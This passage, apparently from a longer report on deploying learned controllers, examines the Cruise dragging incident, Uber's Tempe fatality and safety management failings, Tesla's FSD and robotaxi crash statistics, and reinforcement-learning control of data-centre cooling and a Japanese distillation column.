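The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The Public Utilities Commission opened its own case, with a possible fine of $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024).

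The inquiry's account of good intentions deserves some doubt. A bad connection could explain why the video failed, but not why the dragging was missing from both written reports that NHTSA received, one the day after the crash and the other on 11 October. A paralegal had drafted them with little supervision, but Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had both approved a draft of the first that omitted the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000.

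Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It could not determine from computer records which video the department had seen, and its review did not cover the safety of the cars. Exponent covered the technical causes, but Stanford CIS (2024) points out that heavy redactions hide parts of its report. Stanford CIS also objects to Cruise's phrase "rebuilding" trust, because a company can win people's trust without being trustworthy.

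### A one-month fix and an unfinished repair

On 2 November, one month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would keep a car stationary after this kind of collision. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned later that month. By the end of the year, Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

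Cruise took only a few weeks longer to replace managers than to change the software. But it would have had to demonstrate in operation that the new team would follow the incident plan late at night, call an ambulance and tell regulators the most serious fact first, and it never did. Cruise returned to public roads in 2024 with safety drivers. That December, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

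General Motors might have pulled out even without the crash, since robotaxis were expensive and profits were far off. But the suspension strengthened both of the reasons it gave for leaving. For 14 months Cruise's public driverless service added no exposure, while Waymo's kept growing. A developer whose service isn't running cannot find the rare faults that appear only in use, however good its engineers are.

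### Uber's test programme in Tempe

Uber's self-driving cars still had safety drivers when one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The main account of her death is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions and lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until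 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The safety driver was supposed to act during the pause, but the car gave no warning that it had begun. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

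The pause looks like the decisive mistake, but another setting mattered too. The system could increase its deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the speed lost would have been

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

or about 8 mph, and the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on the build-up of braking from 5 to 20. With that setting and the same maximum, the car would have lost about 16 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

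The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could have served as a fallback controller. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's product, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

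Both kinds of emergency braking were unavailable, so safety depended on the driver. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's errors. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other developers, including Cruise, still used two, according to Fortune (2019). In Tempe, Uber had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, the company still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

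The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also treated it as a predictable result of the job. People watch a machine less closely as its failures become rarer, and this driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company therefore needs stronger supervision as its software improves, even though supervision seems less necessary then.

### The missing safety management system

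By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. By the clean-record arithmetic, that many trips without a death could show only that the chance of a fatal crash was below about one in 17,000 per trip. Drivers had regularly met people crossing the road away from marked crossings, as Herzberg was doing when she was killed, and Uber had used motorised dummies to train drivers for this. But no one had made sure that the software could handle such pedestrians, or that another safeguard would work if it couldn't.

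A safety management system is meant to connect those two things. It is a set of company-wide procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. American aviation regulators divide it into four parts, and the NTSB found fault with Uber's test unit on all four.

Safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety and how they should manage it. The unit had no safety plan and no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager. Under risk management, staff identify hazards and decide what protection they need. Uber removed the Volvo's automatic braking and the second person in the car without adequately replacing either. Assurance means checking that protections still work. Regularly reviewing the driver recordings would have done this. The fourth part, safety promotion, covers training and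 communication. Uber had a rule against using phones, but it was one item in a booklet, and drivers did not sign it separately.

Uber stopped road testing at all its sites the day after the crash. By September 2018 it had software that recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time in the company's own simulation. This result is encouraging but limited, because software can be expected to pass a replay of a crash its engineers have studied. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph. It had put a second person back in the car, kept the Volvo's automatic braking system switched on and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

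Uber expected the organisational work to take much longer. It hired experienced safety managers and created a separate safety department, but in May 2019 it told investigators that a full safety management system would take another four to five years. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

### What operational readiness consists of

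The table sets five elements of operational readiness against the evidence from both companies.

| Element | Cruise | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting that gets the facts to decision-makers | Remote staff saw the collision within seconds, but the incident team first graded it as minor | Checks caught 18 drivers breaking phone rules, yet supervisors seldom reviewed recordings |
| Authority to stop operations | The chief executive called the crash extremely rare, and the fleet kept running | Operations and safety had the same head. After the crash, any employee could request a halt to testing |
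| Enough staff to assist or supervise the cars | The car moved again before remote staff could advise it | One person did the work of two |
| Contact with the emergency services | Neither Cruise nor its contractors called them | The NTSB found the emergency response timely |
| Honest dealing with regulators | Two written reports left out the dragging | The company gave investigators detailed sensor data and operating records |

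Staffing and software design depend on each other. Cruise's remote staff connected quickly, but this did not help because the car did not wait for them. A car that always waits needs enough remote staff to answer even in the busiest hour, or it may block the road, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut.

A written procedure is also weak evidence of readiness. Cruise had a severity scale, an incident plan and a 24-hour remote centre, but they failed to work together on the first night that seriously tested them. Koopman recommends regular practice and a fixed script for passing information from remote staff to the incident team, and he found no mention of such training in the reports.

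### The case that perception and prediction came first

Some evidence suggests that the organisation's failings were secondary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* lists several points at which better driving would have prevented the first impact. Californian law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing, but the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane. It had enough information to predict her collision with the Nissan, and it began braking only about half a second after she entered its path. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also traces the initial impact to limits in the car's programming. If the software had handled any of these moments well, there might have been no injury for Cruise to conceal. In Tempe, Uber's car would have had several seconds to brake if it had tracked Herzberg consistently.

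Cruise employees disputed that anyone could have been expected to prepare for this scenario, which one called an "insane hypothetical". Exponent conceded that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved, and that an attentive driver who felt the impact would not have driven on without checking.

The NTSB argues that a system under development will make perception errors, so the danger depends on what protects people when it does. Both companies could have added protection without waiting for better perception. Uber could have kept the second person and watched its recordings. Cruise could have made every car that hit anything that might be a person wait for remote approval before moving again, or kept safety drivers for longer. Koopman, who strongly criticises the software, also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

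Failures of perception and prediction best explain why the two women were hit, but they poorly explain how the Cruise programme ended. Waymo kept most of its Californian service despite its faults around school buses and work zones, though the comparison is imperfect because those faults had injured no one when it filed its recalls. But part of the department's complaint against Cruise was that it had hidden what its car did, and better perception would not have resolved that.

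### What regulators ask of the organisation

When Herzberg died, Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with a person inside. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive safety drivers, and that experts review the plan before testing began. It also asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments, which were voluntary, mandatory for developers. NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require a safety management system.

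On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case. Auditors must examine the management system, which has to cover the product's whole life, and simulators and other test tools must meet credibility standards (UN News, 2026). The drafts also relied on monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service, according to a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

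The United States does not apply UN regulations of this type, but it takes part in a separate agreement on global technical regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal for similar requirements under that agreement. Each country has to write such rules into its own law.

An audit would probably have caught Uber's problems, because the missing safety plan and the unwatched recordings were easy to find. Cruise's would have been harder to catch, because an auditor who read its incident plan might have approved it. Only a realistic drill would have shown that staff found the plan too laborious to use.

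Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with candour. It makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves, and requires a licensed operator for journeys on which nobody in the car is in charge. These companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties when a death or serious injury follows. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and learn from them without assigning blame. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and as of June 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

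## Tesla: from supervised driving to robotaxis

Tesla sells its customers a learned driving system that they must supervise, a job Uber gave to trained employees, one of whom still looked away at the wrong moment. Tesla collects data from customers' cars and revises the software, aiming to eventually remove the supervisor. In January 2026, a little over five years after its first customer beta, it began robotaxi rides with no employee in the car. By 18 October those robotaxis had driven 3.1 million miles. Their injury record looks good so far, but they have driven too few miles to assess the risk of deaths, and the billions of miles that customers have supervised do not show how safely the software drives alone.

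### From the customer beta to the Cybercab

Tesla's older system, Autopilot, combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights. Tesla released the first FSD beta to a small group of customers in October 2020. In that version, neural networks interpreted the camera images, and hand-written code made many driving decisions. Version 12, which reached customers widely in early 2024, replaced most of that code on city streets with an end-to-end neural network, which turns camera video into steering and speed. To change how the car treats a stop sign, engineers now mostly have to change the training data.

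Tesla opened a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). That year its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the service would reach half the US population by the start of 2026. In December the company began testing with nobody in the front seats, as the news site Electrek reported, and on 22 January 2026 it started removing monitors from the service. By mid-October it had logged driverless miles in six cities in Texas and Florida, more than two-thirds of them in Austin. The law still requires a safety driver for its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area.

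On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into service in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, Electrek reported. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). NHTSA wants to know how Tesla certified that the car meets federal vehicle standards, and whether the company assumed that some standards don't apply to the car. Because the investigation is about legal compliance, its result will provide little evidence of how well the software drives.

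### What a supervisor does to the crash rate

Suppose a driving system makes 100 dangerous errors every million miles, and each would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. A supervisor who catches 99 of every 100 errors reduces the crash rate to one per million miles, so removing the supervisor would multiply it by 100. More generally, removing a supervisor who catches a share c of the errors multiplies the crash rate by 1/(1 − c).

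A hundredfold increase is the upper limit, because some errors would not have caused a crash and some crashes happen with or without a supervisor. If other road users cause one further crash per million miles that no supervisor could prevent, removing the supervisor raises the rate from 2 to 101 crashes per million miles, or about fiftyfold.

The next table works backwards from a supervised record of one crash per million miles, leaving out crashes that other road users cause.

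| Share of dangerous errors the supervisor catches | Dangerous errors per million miles | Average distance between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100,000 miles |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 miles |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 miles |

Software that errs every 100,000 miles under a careless supervisor can produce the same crash record as software that errs every 1,000 miles under an excellent one. More supervised driving would give a more precise estimate of the combined crash rate, but it would not separate the software's reliability from the supervisor's.

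The combined rate is also sensitive to small changes in drivers' attention. If engineers halve the number of errors but drivers catch 98% of them instead of 99%, the crash rate stays the same. People watch a machine less closely as its failures become rarer, as the NTSB argued after the Tempe crash, so the supervised record may understate how much the software has improved.

Driverless miles come much closer to measuring the software, but Tesla also has remote operators who can drive the cars. They were driving in five of the crashes Tesla has reported, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). In July 2025, one operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often operators take over. Waymo's remote staff give advice that the car can reject. They also have a tool for moving a blocked car at up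 to 2 mph, but Waymo says it has used this only in training.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that in four of the five crashes, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. Operators who step in only after the car has stopped probably prevent few crashes at speed, but they do hide how often the software gets stuck.

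### Robotaxi crashes and miles

Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes by the end of September 2026. Motorhead counts 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. Mileage data for the monitored service are incomplete, so the table uses the two dates for which a figure or an estimate exists. The figures in the second row include those in the first.

| Service | Miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles (95% range) |
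|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, June to October 2025 | 250,000 | 4 | 16 (4 to 41) |
| With monitors, June 2025 to early 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | 18 (10 to 29) |
| Driverless, January to September 2026 | nearly 2 million | 24 | 12 (8 to 18) |

The first row comes from Electrek, which also noted that there were no data on how often the monitors prevented a crash. The mileage in the second row is calculated from the crash rate in EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026).

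The crash rate did not jump when the monitors left, which seems to contradict the worked example. Tesla may have improved the software first, or removed monitors only where the cars were already doing well. Another likely reason is that most of these crashes are bumps that a monitor would not have prevented. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph across all 43 reports, and none happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The total is therefore a poor measure of dangerous errors.

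Tesla's mileage does not support Motorhead's argument that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles. Motorhead bases this on driverless crashes, which went from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the driverless fleet had covered 380,000 miles by late July and passed one million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). If it had driven about half a million miles by the end of July, the rate was about 18 crashes per million miles up to then and 10 over the next two months. The apparent improvement could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the rate got worse.

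EVXL compares the monitored service's crash rate, about one every 57,000 miles, with three benchmarks for human drivers. Humans have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles and, by Tesla's estimate, a minor collision every 229,000. Including unreported bumps brings the figure closer to 200,000, which would put the robotaxis' crash rate at about 3.5 times the human rate. Even that benchmark probably misses many bumps at walking pace, which Tesla has to report if its car struck something. However, the monitors were there to prevent crashes, so the software alone might have done worse. Waymo is a more useful comparison because it reports crashes under the same federal rules. It reported fewer than six per million miles in Los Angeles in 2026, about half Tesla's driverless rate, although the streets differ.

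Federal rules let a company withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the description of every robotaxi crash. By September, the descriptions of driverless crashes were readable, but Tesla still redacted those for four Cybercab test cars that crashed that month with human drivers on board. Two of those crashes caused injuries.

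By October 2025 NHTSA was also investigating whether Tesla had complied with the reporting order, because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Crash rates calculated soon after the period they cover may therefore be too low.

### Tesla's safety figures

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the robotaxi had driven 380,000 miles without a notable incident, and that any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. But in May a robotaxi had hit a tree stump in Houston while a remote operator was driving. The distance was also too short to show that the robotaxi is safer than a human driver. The blog Live in the Future (2026) calculates that a human driver,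 assumed to have about 2.8 crashes per million miles, would average 1.06 crashes over that distance and have about a 35% chance (e^(−1.06)) of having none.

The October figures are much stronger. Tesla reported 3.1 million driverless miles with nobody injured, no airbag deployed and no pedestrian or cyclist hit. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If the two counts were comparable, a fleet with the same injury crash rate as human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

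Tesla's injury count and its human benchmark are probably not comparable. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Its human benchmark works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, not far below Waymo's 3.77, which counts every vehicle in an injury crash regardless of which struck first. If Tesla's benchmark also counts every vehicle, the company compared only some of its own injury crashes with all of those involving human drivers.

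A second case is harder to reconcile with the zero. In September a robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one rider claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report, which lists the outcome as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may not count hitting a pothole as a collision, or a rider's claim as an injury.

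If these two are the only injury crashes, the driverless fleet still did better than Tesla's human benchmark, because two crashes are consistent with a true average of up to 7.2, below the benchmark's 9.1. This result applies to the slow streets where Tesla runs the service, with remote operators on call.

Tesla's claims for supervised driving rest on far more miles but weaker comparisons. The company has put FSD at seven times safer than human driving, and its finance chief reportedly said ten. In a June letter that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal identified four faults in the statistics, drawing partly on a Reuters investigation:

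- Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployment, but took the human rate from crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30. A driver may take over from a dangerous manoeuvre more than five seconds before the crash.
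- Its count relies on data the car sends automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

Tesla says the towing data are the closest federal match for the severity of the crashes it tracks. The senators reply that Tesla could have used the separate federal category for airbag deployments. Tesla answers the first two faults better by pointing out that Teslas on FSD also crash less often than Teslas that people drive themselves. That comparison uses similar cars and the same recording equipment. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on and may avoid it in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, so the difference between the two crash rates may partly reflect where and when people use the system.

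NHTSA's crash reports cannot resolve the dispute because the agency does not require companies to report mileage. Motorhead finds 950 Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was on and airbags deployed between January and September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. Use of the system also grew, and the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42%. The failure rate could therefore have fallen, stayed level or risen while the number of crashes grew.

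### The Autopilot recall and the FSD investigations

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with any version of Autopilot, just over two million in the United States. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls for monitoring drivers might not do enough to stop them misusing it, and it sent out a software update with more warnings and checks. NHTSA had spent two years on the case and reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes. It concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

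Four months later NHTSA opened a recall query, as it later did over Waymo's school-bus fix. It objected that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update. That is weak evidence that the remedy failed, since some of the two million cars would crash even with a good one. NHTSA's tests are stronger evidence, because with the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update.

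By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The recall works only if drivers also pay more attention.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether FSD itself breaks traffic laws. Reuters (2025) reported that the investigation covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Cars had driven through red lights and moved into oncoming lanes. EVMagz reported that the number of reports had risen to 80 by December, with 62 from drivers, 14 from Tesla and four from the media. Several of the original cases came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the cars repeated a mistake there, much as Waymo's cars did at the same cones.

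The agency requested detailed information on 3 December. Tesla got some deadlines extended to 23 February 2026, arguing that it had to answer three large requests at once and that keyword searches for traffic violations returned many irrelevant records (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still open in March 2026.

A separate investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD may have failed to respond properly to glare, fog or other poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). According to Electrek, the agency is mainly concerned that FSD does not reliably detect when its cameras can't see. A supervisor may notice the fog anyway,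 but a driverless car has to detect the problem itself. NHTSA usually finishes such an analysis within 18 months, which would be by about September 2027.

In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal records. Redactions limit what the public can learn about the software's role.

### How much a customer fleet helps

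Customers had driven more than 16 billion kilometres (about 10 billion miles) on FSD by October 2026, according to the Russian article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have come up about 100 times, compared with two or three times in all of Waymo's driverless driving. When a customer takes over, the car can record what happened just before, so engineers can use each intervention to look for a possible fault. People also drive Teslas by hand for over 30 billion miles a year in the United States, which gives the company many more examples of ordinary driving to learn from.

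Tesla can also revise the software quickly and send it to customers' cars over the air. Version 15 was close to release in October 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Version 12 had reached most customers less than three years earlier. If reliability grows with accumulated exposure, as in the power law, a company with millions of cars should find rare faults years before one with a few thousand. Tesla also earns money from the software while it is still unreliable, which Cruise and Uber could not do.

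A larger fleet can help to correct faults only once they are noticed, which weakens this argument. If an inattentive driver does not intervene, an error that causes no harm may go unrecorded. Engineers also need to find the useful moments among billions of uneventful miles. Former Tesla employees who labelled these videos told Reuters that they had repeatedly seen cars fail to avoid work zones or nearly hit children. The fleet's data evidently included serious faults, but the labellers were not convinced that Tesla was correcting them. One said they would refuse to ride in its robotaxis.

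The miles are also unevenly spread. More than half of FSD driving is on highways, which the robotaxi service avoids, and customers can switch the system off wherever they expect it to perform poorly. Miles driven in the United States may not prepare the software for other countries. In a Belgian road test, FSD exceeded the speed limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*.

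Waymo, which has a commercial interest in this dispute, calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). The objection has some force, because a company can sell a very good assistance system that relies on people in the rarest and hardest situations, which a driverless car must handle alone. Tesla's driverless miles are the best answer so far, because they show that its cars can drive on slow streets without supervision and without frequent injuries.

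Frequent software updates make that answer harder to apply to later releases. In the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), Koopman warns that safety studies often ignore changes in the software. Every retrained release is partly a new system. The mileage counter on Tesla's website rose by about half a million miles in the week after 18 October. At that pace, the driverless fleet would need about two weeks without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that a new release's injury crash rate is no higher than Tesla's benchmark for human drivers. Showing that the release matches the human death rate would take the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, or about ten years on a single version of the software.

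## Learned controllers in data-centre cooling and chemical plants

A learned controller in a data centre or chemical plant collects operating data more slowly than one used across a fleet of cars. But if it performs badly, staff can usually switch back to the old controls without a shutdown, which nobody can do for a driverless car in traffic. With that protection, several learned controllers have gone from first trial to routine use in one to three years. The companies involved report large energy savings but disclose very little about failures.

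### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced a learned system that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other equipment cooling Google's servers. DeepMind announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill. At that stage data-centre managers decided whether to apply each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

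Operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the system control the equipment directly. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe a loop that repeats every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
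3. The software discards actions that break the operators' safety constraints or that it has little confidence in, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks that action against its own constraints before applying it.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over as the fallback controller.

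At launch, direct control used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later the saving was about 30%. Google had limited the system to a narrow range of settings and planned to widen that range as the technology matured. This limit may explain why direct control saved less than the earlier recommendations had.

Gasparik and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from more data, but the weather could also have contributed. The nine months spanned several seasons, and one operator said the system used winter conditions to make colder water. A comparison with a historical baseline doesn't separate the two causes unless it adjusts for the weather.

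### Two commercial buildings

A later trial gives much better evidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*) tested a similar controller, BCOOLER, with the building-controls supplier Trane. One site was a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both had chiller plants, which make cold water to cool the air, and normally ran them on hand-written rules.

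In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions how to earn the highest numerical reward. BCOOLER's reward was higher when the plant used less energy. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within 59 fixed limits on those settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on outcomes, such as water temperature, that were subject to 24 other limits.

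The networks' disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is their average prediction for an outcome, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions and u is the upper limit, an action passed only if

μ + σ ≤ u

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and σ is 0.5°F. An action with a predicted temperature of 44.2°F would pass because adding σ gives 44.7°F, while a prediction of 44.6°F would fail because the total is 45.1°F. BCOOLER usually chose the passing action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain action to gather data, and engineers retrained the networks every day.

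Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rule-based controller running the cooling on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and found savings of 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. These figures are more convincing than Google's earlier ones because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season, and Trane had tuned the rules beforehand.

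The savings grew during the trial. The researchers suggest three possible reasons, whose effects they could not separate: more training data, software fixes and autumn weather, which left more room for improvement. BCOOLER also ran only on alternate days, so it controlled each building for about six weeks in total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly counts the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Google's data-centre system is a learned controller whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. The survey does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues, many of them Google or DeepMind staff, describe its algorithm as similar to BCOOLER's.

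Most of the paper concerns practical problems, which companies rarely describe in such detail.

| Problem | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The old rules had seldom varied the settings | The networks predicted energy use from other conditions and ignored the settings they were meant to help choose | Engineers selected the inputs by hand and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own control |
| Sensors gave missing, stuck or impossible readings, or used the wrong units | Bad data entered training and control | Engineers added automatic checks and repaired or dropped bad data |
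| Some limits conflicted | No permitted action remained | Engineers and Trane found the conflicts and relaxed limits |
| Chillers could not switch on and off more than once in two hours | The networks looked only 15 minutes ahead | Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers |

The networks predicted well as long as the settings stayed the same, so engineers could not detect the first problem from ordinary accuracy scores. They found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. This test became the main criterion for releasing a new model.

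The plant also changed during use. Dirt and mineral deposits slowly made the chillers less efficient until someone cleaned them, and temperature sensors drifted. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted 45°F. That saved energy, but if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced 47°F water until the networks learned the new relationship.

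### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest record of direct control comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR owned it until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and use as much waste heat as possible, which reduced the need for steam. Rain or snow could suddenly upset this balance, and conventional automatic control had not been able to maintain it.

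Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, applied Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning method it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Dynamic policy programming limits how much each round of learning can change the controller's behaviour, which makes training more stable. According to Yokogawa (2022), FKDPP needs relatively few learning trials even with many sensors and valves.

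The controller learned on a simulator of the plant, so its early mistakes did no damage. Engineers then checked its behaviour against live data and past operating data, including periods with problems. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article.

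FKDPP controlled the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that all the product met its specifications and that staff essentially only had to monitor the process. The plant's emergency shutdown system remained active, as did its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. Staff had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

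Operators were at first less comfortable with the AI than the results suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls several phone calls during the trial from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it.

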